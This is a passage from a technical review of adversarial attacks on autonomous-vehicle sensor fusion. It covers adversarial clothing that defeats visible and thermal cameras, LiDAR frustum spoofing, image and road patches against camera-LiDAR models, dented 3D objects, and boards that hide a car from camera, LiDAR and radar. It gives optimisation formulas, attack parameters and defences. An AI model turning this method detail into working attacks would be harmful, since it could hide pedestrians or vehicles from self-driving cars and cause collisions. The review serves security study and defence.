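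1/6 × 64% + 5/6 × 14% ≈ 22%

The measured average was 27.5 percent, so the lower rate does not show that the original figures were wrong. The original tests also used YOLOv3 and counted a person as hidden if the confidence was below 0.7, while Zhu and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.6, newer detectors and longer distances. Their retest mainly shows that the original rates don't apply to a person who turns around.

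### What the transfer table shows

Zhu and colleagues then tested digitally whether clothing designed to mislead one detector also misled others. They used the four detectors from the main test and four that had not been used to design the clothing.

| Clothing made against | Early: Prob-E | Middle: Prob-M | Late: Prob-L | Independent: YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-E | 100.0% | 99.0% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
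| Prob-M | 81.8% | 100.0% | 39.0% | 0.4% |
| Prob-L | 92.8% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv11 pair | 61.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 98.4% |
| All four | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 96.2% |

| Clothing made against | Early: RPN-E | Middle: AR-CNN | Late: RPN-L | Independent: D-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prob-E | 95.4% | 67.8% | 96.2% | 48.6% |
| Prob-M | 92.4% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 70.6% |
| Prob-L | 91.2% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
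| YOLOv11 pair | 87.0% | 42.0% | 78.6% | 70.4% |
| All four | 94.8% | 76.4% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

The type of fusion cannot be the main explanation for how well an attack transfers, since two models with the same type can differ by 85 percentage points. In the first row of the first table, clothing made against the early-fusion model Prob-E transferred worse the later a system combined its sensors. It misled the middle-fusion model Prob-M in 99.0 percent of cases, the late-fusion model Prob-L in 11.2 percent and the independent pair in 1.0 percent. But in the second table, the same clothing misled another late-fusion model, RPN-L, in 96.2 percent of cases and another independent pair, D-DETR, in 48.6 percent.

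The target model explains more. RPN-E and RPN-L, both from 2016, were easy to mislead with any of the clothing, while the YOLOv11 pair resisted everything that had not been designed against it. Prob-E, Prob-M and Prob-L come from the same 2022 paper, so the 99.0 percent result between two of them may partly reflect a shared design. The table also has no row for a random pattern. In the main digital test, a random pattern misled Prob-E in 15.6 percent of cases and Prob-L in 3.4 percent, but there is no such figure for the 2016 models, so it is unclear how much of their failure is due to transfer.

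Fusion could still affect transfer. Clothing made against Prob-L misled Prob-E in 92.8 percent of cases, while clothing made against Prob-E misled Prob-L in 11.2 percent. A late-fusion system can still find a person if only one camera's detector does, so clothing that defeats it probably has to work in both bands. An early-fusion model might fail just because its combined input looks unfamiliar. However, defeating the YOLOv11 pair also requires success in both bands, and clothing made against Prob-L misled that pair in only 0.8 percent of cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train models that differ only in where they merge the data.

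Clothing designed against all four kinds of detector at once had higher success rates, but the gains were largest on the four models used in the design. On the other four, it averaged 91.9 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for clothing designed against Prob-L alone. Including a difficult target in the design therefore seems to provide most of the benefit.

These results all show transfer between models rather than between sensors, because every target received both a visible and a thermal image of clothing designed for both. The near-zero success rates for the YOLOv11 pair could have revealed more about the sensors if the table had shown which camera's detector found the wearer. Zhu and colleagues apparently counted a success only if both detectors missed the person, so the clothing may have misled one of them often and the other almost never.

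### Defences

Zhu and colleagues tested eight defences, and their clothing still succeeded in at least 70 percent of cases against each. One defence was adversarial training, four altered the image before detection, for example by compressing it, and three, including Jedi, looked for adversarial patterns. This last kind of defence is especially likely to blank out too much of the person when the clothing covers most of the body.

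Earlier patches were easier to counter, but no defence was consistently the best.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Filling in the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPPA (thermal only) | 86.21% | 36.89% | 66.09% |
| Hu and Shi (both cameras) | 98.17% | 68.31% | 33.72% |
| Wei and colleagues (both cameras) | 73.33% | 50.00% | not tested |

The figure for UPPA after adversarial training uses a pattern that Hu and colleagues recomputed against the retrained detector. The original pattern succeeded in only 28.16 percent of cases. "Filling in" means replacing the patch with plausible surroundings. This test assumes that the defender already knows where the patch is, so its result is the best the method could achieve.

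Filling in worked better against Hu and Shi's joint attack than against UPPA, possibly because a joint attack fails if either detector recovers the object, so the defender needs to repair only one of the two images. The comparison is rough, since one attack hides vehicles and the other hides people.

The different results from adversarial training may also be due to the training examples. Hu and colleagues trained their detector on patterns from the attack itself. Zhu and colleagues cite the original 2014 method, which used small pixel changes. If they applied it in that form, that would help explain why it gave little protection against large pieces of print and film.

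### The missing comparison

Zhu and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Hu and Shi all claim that a pattern made for either a colour or a thermal camera does not work on the other. Their main experiments do not measure how often a thermal detector misses a person wearing a pattern designed only for the colour camera. The claim is very plausible for ink on thin cloth, but a printed object can affect a thermal image in two other ways.

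First, the material a pattern is printed on may block body heat. A sheet of cardboard held in front of the chest can appear in a thermal image as a cool rectangle, whatever is printed on it. Wei and colleagues' plain shapes suggest how large the effect could be, although they used insulating material, which blocks heat better than cardboard. A circle lowered the thermal detector's average precision by 42.28 percentage points, while an upright or sideways rectangle lowered it by less than 10.

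Second, printed colours can reach different temperatures, for instance because dark ink absorbs more sunlight. Long and colleagues describe an earlier patch of theirs, CDUPatch, which attacks both cameras by linking printed colours to the thermal responses they produce. The same effect means that a pattern designed only for a colour camera might also leave a faint thermal image.

A direct test would therefore compare the computed print with an ordinary shirt and two further controls: a random print in the same colours and the blank material. Both cameras would record the same person in each, indoors and in sunlight. If the thermal detector misses the person as often in the blank material as in the computed print, the cause is blocked heat. If it misses them as often in the random print, the colours are enough. To show that the adversarial pattern itself had transferred, the computed print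 would have to cause more misses than either of these controls.

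## When deceiving one sensor misleads a fused system

Zhu and colleagues' clothing had to work in both visible and infrared light because the systems it targeted used both kinds of camera. But researchers have misled systems that combine sensors by deceiving only one, while the other recorded the scene correctly.

### The argument for fusion as protection

If an attacker makes a false car appear in a LiDAR's point cloud, the camera still shows an empty road. If they hide a real car from the camera, the LiDAR still measures its surface. A system that combines both kinds of data should therefore be harder to deceive than a model that uses only one. Khan and colleagues found defences based on several sensors in 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed, often without evidence that the fusion step could handle the attack.

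Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a simple attack that added up to 200 false LiDAR points in the pattern of a partly hidden car, regardless of what the camera showed. At close range, the attack often made models that used only LiDAR detect a car that wasn't there. Against three of the four models that also used a camera, its success rate was generally below 5 percent. The exception was EPNET, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

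The protection depends on three assumptions. First, the undisturbed sensor has to record the same object, including the property the attacker is faking. Darkness or another vehicle can prevent this, so a missing detection doesn't always indicate an attack. Second, the system has to give the undisturbed sensor enough weight. Third, disagreement has to lead to a safe action, which is difficult with only two sensors because there is no third to help show which one is wrong. The vehicle may be hit from behind if it brakes for a phantom, or run into a real obstacle if it ignores the detection.

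### How much weight the deceived sensor has

A simple way to combine two detectors is to average their scores:

fused score = w × camera score + (1 − w) × LiDAR score

where w is the camera's weight. Suppose the system reports an object if the fused score is at least 0.50. In one invented attack, a patch hides a real car from the camera, which gives it a score of 0.10, while the LiDAR gives it 0.80. In another, false points create a phantom that scores 0.90 on the LiDAR and 0.05 on the camera.

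| Camera's weight | Real car hidden from the camera | Phantom in the LiDAR data |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.59, detected | 0.65, reported |
| 45% | 0.49, missed | 0.52, reported |
| 60% | 0.38, missed | 0.39, rejected |

With a camera weight of 30 percent, the LiDAR outweighs the deceived camera and the system still detects the car, but it also accepts the phantom. With these scores, no weight stops both attacks, because the system detects the car only if the camera's weight is below about 43 percent and rejects the phantom only if the weight is above about 47 percent.

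Fusion rules that don't use averages have the same tradeoff. If a system reports whatever either sensor detects, an attacker must deceive both sensors to hide an object but only one to create a phantom. If the system requires both sensors to agree, deceiving one is enough to hide an object, but a phantom must appear in both.

### False points in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues also found an attack that is consistent with the camera image. It works because a single image shows an object's direction but does not directly measure its distance. For example, a point 25 metres away and 1 metre to the side appears in the same place as one 32 metres away and 1.28 metres to the side. The box that a detector draws around a car in the image therefore corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, which widens with distance from the camera.

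In a frustum attack, the attacker places false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, inside the car's frustum. The camera shows a car in that direction, so the camera data appear to confirm the false points.

Frustum PointNet, one of the models they tested, uses this region to locate cars. It finds a car in the image, collects the LiDAR points in the car's frustum, and uses them to place a single 3D box. In one example, the real car was 25 metres away and had 238 points. When the researchers added 20 randomly scattered points about 7 metres behind it, the model placed its box around the false points and missed the real car. The camera had correctly shown that there was a car and in which direction, but the model relied on LiDAR for distance, so the false points changed its distance estimate.

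The researchers simulated the attack on seven models, four of which used both sensors. They varied the number of false points and their distance from the real car, testing more than 75 million combinations across the models and cars. Almost 100 percent of cars 15 to 40 metres away were "attackable", meaning that at least one combination created a phantom. At 35 metres, the attacker could hide about half of the real cars from every model except EPNET.

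These figures give the share of cars on which at least one attack setting worked. If an attacker could choose from 500 settings, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one would work on 99 percent of cars. The real settings are not independent, but the near-100 percent figure still can't be compared directly with the 5 percent for the simple attack. It shows that the weakness is widespread, not that an attacker would usually succeed on the first try.

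Two case studies tested whether the false detections would get past a tracker. In the first, at a simulated intersection, the researchers made ten injections of 65 points each behind a car over two seconds, moving the points so that the car seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The tracker accepted detections from eight of the ten injections, and the resulting track predicted a collision about a second later. In the second, on a motorway, five injections over one second made a car that was keeping pace with the victim appear to accelerate away, which could make the victim's cruise control speed up.

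Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, analyses each sensor's data separately and then merges the results. When Hallyburton and colleagues added false LiDAR points in front of a real car in recorded simulator data, Apollo began emergency braking. In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng, Choi and colleagues attribute the attack's success to Apollo giving more weight to LiDAR. This matches the 30 percent row in the example, where the camera's evidence is not enough to reject a phantom object.

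The physical evidence is more limited. In tests on a Velodyne VLP-16, the researchers moved a cluster of false points back and forth behind a real car, but both the attacker and the sensor were stationary. The models date from 2020 or earlier. The VLP-16 also fires in a predictable sequence. On newer LiDARs with randomised timing, the false points would stay inside the frustum but spread out, and the study does not show whether the attack would still work.

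### An attack through the camera alone

Cheng and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the attacker changes only the camera image. LiDAR usually contributes more than cameras to finding objects in 3D. One of the models they tested, BEVFusion-MIT, has a reported mean average precision (mAP, average precision averaged over object types) of 0.333 with cameras alone, 0.576 with LiDAR alone and 0.664 with both. One might therefore expect a false image to do little harm.

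It can do more because these models merge learned features, not finished detections. In simplified form, a fused feature c combines an image feature a with a LiDAR feature b:

c = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂. If a patch changes a by Δ, it changes c by w₁ × Δ, even though b is still correct. Later layers then calculate the detections from many such features. In the weighted-score example, the deceived camera could do no worse than contribute a score of zero. A feature need not have such a limit, so a large change can make up for a small weight.

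To find out where a model is vulnerable, the researchers blended the original image x with a computed pattern p:

x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × p

M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 0 keeps the original and 1 replaces it with the pattern. They then adjusted both the pattern and the mask to

minimise over p and M: average squared detection score + λ × average squared value of M

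The first term favours changes that make objects disappear. The second penalises changes to the image, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. M therefore stays high only where changes lower the detection scores most, so it maps the areas of the image to which the model is sensitive.

They applied this to six camera-LiDAR models and one camera-only model, BEVFormer. In four of the fused models and in BEVFormer, the sensitive areas were mainly the objects themselves. In the other two fused models, BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU, the sensitive areas covered the whole scene, including the road. The researchers then computed patches for the back of a car and for the road surface, and added them to recorded images.

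| Model | Score of target car, no patch | Score, patch on the car | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
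| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The patch on the car lowered the car's average detection score below the threshold of 0.3 in every model. LiDAR helped only modestly, since the score fell by 69 to 89 percent in the fused models and by 90 percent in the camera-only one. The patch on the road affected only the two BEVFusion models, where it also hid other nearby objects. It had almost no effect on BEVFormer, even though that model had no second sensor.

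Cheng and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image, while BEVFormer and at least three of the other fused models use a convolutional network with small local filters. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the sensitive areas on its sensitivity map became more concentrated on objects. This supports their explanation, but they did not report repeating the road attack on the retrained model.

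The tests favoured the attacker. Cheng and colleagues had full access to the models, designed each patch on the first half of a recording and tested it on the second half. They made the road patch for a car waiting at one particular traffic light. In a separate test, a larger road patch reduced the mAP of BEVFusion-PKU by 59 percent at 9 metres but by less than 1 percent at 10 metres.

For a physical test, the researchers printed a road patch, photographed three people near it, and replaced the front-camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The people's average detection score fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, which showed other people in similar positions, so no LiDAR scanned the printed patch. A flat sheet would hardly change the shape of the road, but the experiment did not test a complete fused system.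 The models also predate 2025.

### Cameras combined with radar

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five older models that combine camera and radar data in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. RADIANT and CRN detect objects in 3D, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and a version of DORN that uses radar estimate the distance to what each part of the image shows. CRN, the more accurate of the two detectors, dates from 2023.

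The researchers altered recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, changing either the front-camera images or the radar points but never both. They used eight camera perturbations:

- Gaussian, median and bilateral blur, which imitate a dirty lens
- vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur, modelled on the Poltergeist attack on image stabilisation
- LensAttack, in which an extra lens in front of the camera magnifies or shrinks part of the scene

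The three radar perturbations changed the measured distances, added false points, or removed real ones. The table compares vertical motion blur with the strongest version of each radar perturbation. It shows the change in mAP for the detectors (a fall is worse) and the change in mean error for the distance estimators (a rise is worse).

| Model | Weakest blur | Strongest blur | Radar distances changed by 200% | 50% false points added | 70% of points removed |
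|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | −20% | −25% | −4% | −2% | −3% |
| CRN (detection) | −14% | −25% | −8% | −7% | −3% |
| RC-PDA (distance) | +48% | +175% | +21% | +2% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance) | +251% | +412% | +13% | +2% | +3% |
| DORN (distance) | +104% | +333% | +17% | +1% | +2% |

Each percentage is relative to the result without an attack in the same test, because these baselines differ. For example, CRN's baseline mAP was 0.473 in the camera tests and 0.575 in the radar tests. The study gives two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the set with the larger increases.

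Zhou and colleagues write that even the weakest vertical blur reduced detection performance by about 20 percent and increased distance errors by 251 percent. These figures are for the worst-affected model in each task. The blur harmed CRN and RC-PDA much less, but still more than any of the radar perturbations did.

The results for the two detectors may also understate the harm to detection ahead of the car. Under the strongest settings of most camera perturbations, both detectors lost about a quarter of their mAP, and stronger blur often made little further difference. But the researchers altered only the front camera of the six on each nuScenes vehicle. If the mAP covers all directions, the remaining detections may come largely from the other five cameras, and detection ahead of the car may have fallen by much more than a quarter.

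### Why the radar perturbations did less harm

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use each sensor. A camera image covers the whole scene densely, whereas the radar in nuScenes provides only scattered points. The detectors usually propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, which removes many false points. The models also learn to give uncertain radar points less weight. The distance estimators use radar measurements more directly, which would explain why false distances affected them more.

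This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by disabling the filters or changing the weights. Removing 70 percent of the radar points also had only a small effect, which suggests another explanation: false radar data has little effect partly because the models make little use of radar. The smallest differences may not be meaningful, since adding 10 percent false points raised RADIANT's mAP from 0.380 to 0.386 and CRN's from 0.575 to 0.582.

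The study also didn't look for the most harmful radar signal. All its perturbations were simulated and untargeted, meaning they aimed to lower overall performance rather than to hide or create a particular object. An attacker creating a phantom car would group the false points and keep them consistent over time. If the points were in line with a real car, as in a frustum attack, a filter that matches radar points to objects in the image might keep them. The low figures therefore show that these models tolerate general radar errors, but they don't show whether the models would resist a carefully designed false echo.

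### What decides the outcome

A fused system's reliance on a sensor affects how easily deceiving that sensor misleads it, but accuracy on ordinary data is an unreliable measure of that reliance. In Cheng and colleagues' models, LiDAR contributed more than the cameras, and random noise in the LiDAR data did more harm than random noise in the images. But an image patch computed to mislead the model was enough to hide a car. Zhou and colleagues' radar perturbations are closer to random noise than to such a patch, which is another reason not to treat their small effects as an upper limit on what deceiving radar can do.

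The stage at which a system merges its sensor data determines how an error spreads. When a model merges features, a false image can alter the values from which it calculates every detection. Merging finished detections keeps the other sensor's result intact, but Apollo did this and still braked for a phantom. None of these studies compared models that differed only in where they merged data, so they cannot show how much of the vulnerability is due to the type of fusion. Zhou and colleagues included no early-fusion models because they found none with public code. They classify DORN as late fusion, but it joins features from the two sensors, which is middle fusion under Wei and colleagues' scheme.

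The outcome also depends on what the system does when its sensors disagree. A weighted average produces a single score, so the disagreement is lost unless the system records it separately. Zhou and colleagues suggest continuously estimating each sensor's reliability, reducing the weight of a doubtful one, and switching to the other if necessary, but they did not build or test such a system. They also point out that disagreement alone does not show which sensor is wrong. A frustum attack may not cause a disagreement at all, because the camera shows a car in the same direction as the spoofed one.

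None of these attacks demonstrates transfer between sensor types. A model that used only LiDAR would have received the same points with and without Cheng and colleagues' patch, so the patch could not have misled it. In the frustum attack, the camera image was unaltered, so a camera-only detector would still have found the real car in its correct place. The fused systems failed because of how they used data from the deceived sensor, even though the other sensor's data remained correct.

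## Deceiving several sensors at once, and checking sensors against each other

The frustum attack and the road patch each left one sensor undisturbed, so the vehicle still had correct data that a better system might have used. A joint attack leaves no such data because it misleads every sensor. The attacker can use a single object, or send each sensor its own false signal and make the signals agree. A single object is in the same place for every sensor, but its design has to fool all of them. An attacker who sends separate signals can tailor each one to its sensor, but has to keep them aligned in space and time.

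### One shape for camera and LiDAR

LiDAR and cameras both respond to an object's shape, although LiDAR does not record colour. A dent in a traffic cone moves the points that LiDAR measures on its surface and changes the shading in a photograph. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used this to compute the shapes of objects that a self-driving system would fail to detect and therefore hit.

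They started with a 3D model of an ordinary object, whose surface is a mesh of small triangles, and simulated both sensors. One program calculated where the LiDAR's beams would hit the mesh, and another drew the mesh into the camera image. Both used the same position for the object and accounted for where each sensor sits on the car. The researchers then moved the corners of the triangles so as to

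minimise over S: E[ LiDAR confidence(t(S)) + camera confidence(t(S)) ] + λ × roughness(S)

where S is the shape, t a random rotation and shift, and E the average over these. The roughness term keeps the surface smooth enough to print. No corner could move more than 2 centimetres along any axis, so the object still looked like a slightly worn cone.

The LiDAR models posed a problem for this method because they divide space into cells and use figures such as the number of points in each cell. If a point moves within its cell, the count stays the same, and if it crosses the border, the count jumps by one. Neither tells the attacker in which direction to move the surface. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve. For a cell of width 1 centred at m, a point at u counts as inside to the degree

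1/2 − 1/2 × tanh( μ × (|u − m| − 1/2) )

where μ sets the steepness, and the program multiplies the values for the three dimensions. A simpler method, linear interpolation, is much less accurate. A point 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre of its cell would count as only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 of a point, although it is clearly inside. The steep curve gives almost exactly 1.

Cao and colleagues tested the shapes on four combinations of a LiDAR model and a camera model, taken from Apollo and Autoware.AI. They used 100 recorded scenes in which the models had detected the ordinary version of the object, and counted an attack as successful only if both models missed the altered version. The success rate was 100 percent for a traffic cone and a bench, and 91 to 97 percent for a large toy car.

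Random dents of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8 percent of scenes, so damage alone does not explain the result. A trial-and-error search without gradients hid it in 9 percent, even though it tried twice as many shapes.

Objects computed against one combination of models also misled the others in about 75 percent of cases on average. This figure probably overstates how well the objects would transfer to an unfamiliar system. The four combinations pair two LiDAR models with two camera models, so in two thirds of the transfer tests the new target shared one model with the old one. A shape computed against the LiDAR model alone would be an interesting test of transfer between sensor types, since the camera would also record its dents.

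### The physical test was smaller than it sounds

Early in the project, the researchers printed a full-size object, a 75-centimetre cube, and tested it with a LiDAR on the roof of a car. An older Apollo model detected the cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 frames for an ordinary box of the same size. This is good evidence for the LiDAR half of the attack, but the test did not include a camera, and the researchers then lost access to the car.

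They tested both sensors together only in miniature, using a printed cone and road at a scale of 1 to 6.67. The sensors were a phone camera and a real LiDAR whose measurements they scaled up. The models detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, but both missed the computed cone at 18 of the 20. With so few positions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 68 to 99 percent. All the positions corresponded to a cone only 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors.

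Cao and colleagues tested whether the vehicle would crash by running Apollo in a driving simulator at 30 kilometres per hour. The simulated vehicle hit the computed cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one every time. The published tests therefore cover each step of the attack, but none combines a full-size object, both real sensors and a self-driving vehicle. The models date from 2021 or earlier. All four combinations merged finished detections by fixed rules, and none included radar. Cao and colleagues suggest that adding radar might make the attack harder, but point out that changes in shape can affect radar too.

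### Boards that affect camera, LiDAR and radar

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that made the visible-thermal clothing, designed their attack from the start to deceive radar as well as cameras and LiDAR. They place small flat boards near a car to hide it from a vehicle approaching from behind. Each board has a separate feature for each sensor, rather than one property that all three respond to. A printed pattern misleads the camera's model, extra LiDAR points near the car mislead the LiDAR's model, and a smooth metal surface reduces the radar echo.

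The metal blocks part of the radar's signal on its way to the car and reflects it to the side like a tilted mirror, so less energy returns to the radar. In the earlier CFAR example, the car's echo had a strength of 50 and the threshold was 10, so the radar would stop detecting the car once more than four fifths of its echo was gone. Small boards can achieve this because a few parts of a car return most of the energy. This method weakens the echo without transmitting anything, whereas MadRadar hid a car by transmitting a signal that raised the threshold.

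The researchers measured how much each property of the boards mattered to each sensor. They varied one property at a time in 100 recorded scenes and noted how far the model's confidence in the car moved between its lowest and highest value. (For position, they also adapted the colours to each place.)

| | Position | Size | Orientation | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.15 | No effect |
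| Camera | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.12 | Large, not measured |
| Radar | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 | No effect |

The attacker can choose the colours for the camera without affecting the radar, and tilt the board for the radar with little effect on the camera. The visible-thermal clothing had to divide its area between print and film, but here the same area works against both sensors. The attacker does have to compromise on the board's position, which matters to all three sensors, so Zhu and colleagues searched for good positions first and then adjusted the rest.

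### Results on the road

In the main test, at two locations, the researchers repeatedly drove a car with all three sensors from 30 metres to 5 metres away from a parked car while two drones held the boards. In a second test, they disguised the boards as advertising on the parked car. The table shows the share of frames in which each sensor's model detected the car.

| | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | At least one |
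|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boards (343 frames) | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards held by drones (351 frames) | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| No advertising (161 frames) | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards disguised as advertising (138 frames) | 6% | 1% | 0% | 6–7% |

Zhu and colleagues counted a frame as a success only if all three models missed the car, and by that measure the attack with drones succeeded in 90 percent of frames. This standard is strict because a car that all three models miss stays hidden under any rule that combines their detections. With the drones, no model detected the car until it was less than 15 metres away, and between 5 and 10 metres at least one detected it in 24 percent of frames. When the researchers fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the simulated vehicle hit the car in both places. Without the boards, it had stopped 8 metres short.

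The test recorded real objects with real sensors, which makes it stronger than Cao and colleagues' miniature road. But the 351 frames are not independent trials, and the researchers had full access to the models and chose the locations. The camera and LiDAR models, YOLOv3 and PointPillars, date from 2018 and 2019, and the radar software used no learned model. The experiment shows that a third sensor does not guarantee protection, but it does not show how a current system would perform.

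In a comparison on recorded scenes with simulated radar, adding radar stopped an earlier attack on camera and LiDAR that placed a 3D-printed object on the car's roof. The camera's model detected the car in 1 percent of scenes and the LiDAR's in 51 percent, but the radar detected it in every scene, so the attack never succeeded. Without radar, it would have succeeded in 48 or 49 percent. The boards hid the car from all three sensors in 94 percent of the same scenes. When their positions were random and everything else was still optimised, they succeeded in 1 percent, so having boards near the car was not enough.

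### Fusion models that lean on one sensor

Zhu and colleagues also computed boards against six learned fusion models, which merge features or use one sensor's data to choose where to search in another's. The boards reduced the detection rates of all six models from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent.

The researchers then estimated how much each model relied on each sensor by changing only the boards' positions (for LiDAR), only their colours (for the camera) or only their orientation (for radar). By this measure, LiDAR accounted for 81 percent of the effect on BEVFusion, a camera-LiDAR model, and radar for 99 percent of the effect on RRPN, a camera-radar model. The effect on Weighted Box Fusion, which merges finished detections from all three sensors, was split more evenly, with 37 percent from LiDAR, 35 from the camera and 28 from radar.

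Zhu and colleagues conclude that many fusion models treat all but one sensor as auxiliary. The exact shares they assign to each sensor are doubtful. According to their own table, moving the boards affected the camera and radar at least as much as the LiDAR, so some of the effect they attribute to LiDAR may have come from the other sensors. Even a sensor with a low share isn't safe to ignore. Cheng and colleagues hid cars from BEVFusion with an image patch alone, although the camera's share for that model was only 19 percent.

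As a defence, Zhu and colleagues retrained the models to be less sensitive to objects in the positions the attack tends to use. This lowered the attack's success rate from 94 to 50 percent without reducing the detection of cars when there was no attack. They do not report testing the defence against an attacker who knew about the retraining.

### Cross-Modal Phantom

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan simulated coordinated signals that create a false object. They used no projector or laser, and instead edited 400 recorded driving scenes from KITTI, a public dataset. They pasted a picture of a car or pedestrian into each image and a matching cluster of points into each point cloud, placing the false object 20 to 40 metres ahead.

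The attack counted as successful if the model reported the right type of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. This happened in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5 percent. The rate was 88 percent for cars (176 of 200) and 83 percent for pedestrians (166 of 200).

The pedestrian success rate is sensitive to the confidence threshold. Half of the successful pedestrian detections had a confidence of 0.56 or less, so a threshold just above that would cut the success rate from 83 percent to about 41 percent. The success rate for cars, which had a median confidence of 0.79, would fall much less.

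More seriously, the result does not show that the attack defeated fusion. The detector, PointPillars, normally takes only LiDAR data. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that attaches image features to each LiDAR point before PointPillars processes it, but they don't name the network that produced the features or show how much the pipeline relied on them. They also report no test with the false points alone, so PointPillars might have detected the phantoms just as often without the pasted pictures. Sato and colleagues' simulated false cars misled five LiDAR detectors in 80 to 100 percent of cases when the sensor did not randomise its timing, so Khan and Hasan's 85.5 percent is no higher than one would expect from LiDAR alone.

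One of Khan and Hasan's own examples suggests the same thing. Its caption attributes a phantom pedestrian to the injected points and mentions no change to the image.

Three more tests on the same scenes would show whether the attack depends on agreement between the sensors: one with only the points, one with only the picture, and one with both but in different directions. If the points alone succeeded in, say, 10 percent of scenes and the aligned pair in 85 percent, that agreement would explain the higher rate. If the points alone also reached 85 percent, the picture would have added nothing. The mismatched pair would show whether the system detects a contradiction.

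The survey by Khan and colleagues includes a similar simulation of combined infrared and LiDAR spoofing. The survey shares two authors with *Cross-Modal Phantom*, so its simulation is not independent confirmation.

### Checking position, size, motion and timing

A phantom has to agree with itself in several ways, and a system can check each of them.

| Check | What the system compares | What it can expose | What still passes |
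|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The LiDAR box, projected into the image, and the camera box | A phantom that only one sensor records | False points in line with a real car |
| Size | The height implied by the image and the distance, and the height of the LiDAR box | Points at a very wrong distance | A modest error in distance |
| Motion | The change in distance and the speed that radar measures | A false echo with the wrong phase | A false echo with a matching phase |
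| Timing | When each sensor first records the object | Signals that start or move at different times | Synchronised signals |

The frustum attack passes a position check based on box overlap, but a size check might catch it, since

height = height in pixels × distance / focal length

with the focal length in pixels. For a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 25 metres away spans 60 pixels. If false points place it 32 metres away, the same 60 pixels imply a height of 1.92 metres. That is too tall for most cars but normal for a van, so the check helps only if the system also knows what type of vehicle it is looking at.

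Motion can expose a phantom that passes the position check in every scan. Suppose an attacker injects LiDAR points that come closer and adds a radar echo at the same distances, but doesn't control the echo's phase:

| Time | Distance from LiDAR | Distance from radar | Closing speed from LiDAR | Closing speed from radar phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 40 m | 40 m | – | 0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 39 m | 39 m | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |
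| 0.2 s | 38 m | 38 m | 10 m/s | 0 m/s |

If two sensors agree perfectly on an object's position, but one measures it approaching at 10 metres per second and the other measures it standing still, the measurements can't both be right. The system has to compare speeds in the same direction, because radar phase gives only the speed towards or away from the sensor. A real car crossing the road straight ahead has a radar speed near zero however fast it is going.

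Timing is difficult for an attacker who uses two devices. According to Khan and Hasan, vehicles align camera frames and LiDAR scans to within tens of milliseconds, and both false signals have to arrive in the same cycle while the target vehicle keeps moving.

Another check could expose the simulated phantoms. The simulation added points to each scene without removing the real ones behind them, so the LiDAR appeared to detect objects through the false car. A phantom injected with a real laser could avoid this by replacing the true points.

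None of these checks works well against a physical object. The dented cone and the boards are where the sensors record them, and they move and reflect as real objects do. If a hiding attack succeeds completely, the checks also have no mismatch to find, because all the sensors indicate an empty road. A tracker that had already followed the car from farther away might detect that it had vanished from every sensor at once, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

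### Why honest sensors disagree

Sensors in different places have different views. A roof-mounted LiDAR may see over a parked car that blocks a lower camera. Fog can hide a pedestrian from the camera and LiDAR while the radar still receives an echo. A dark surface may reflect too little light for the LiDAR to detect.

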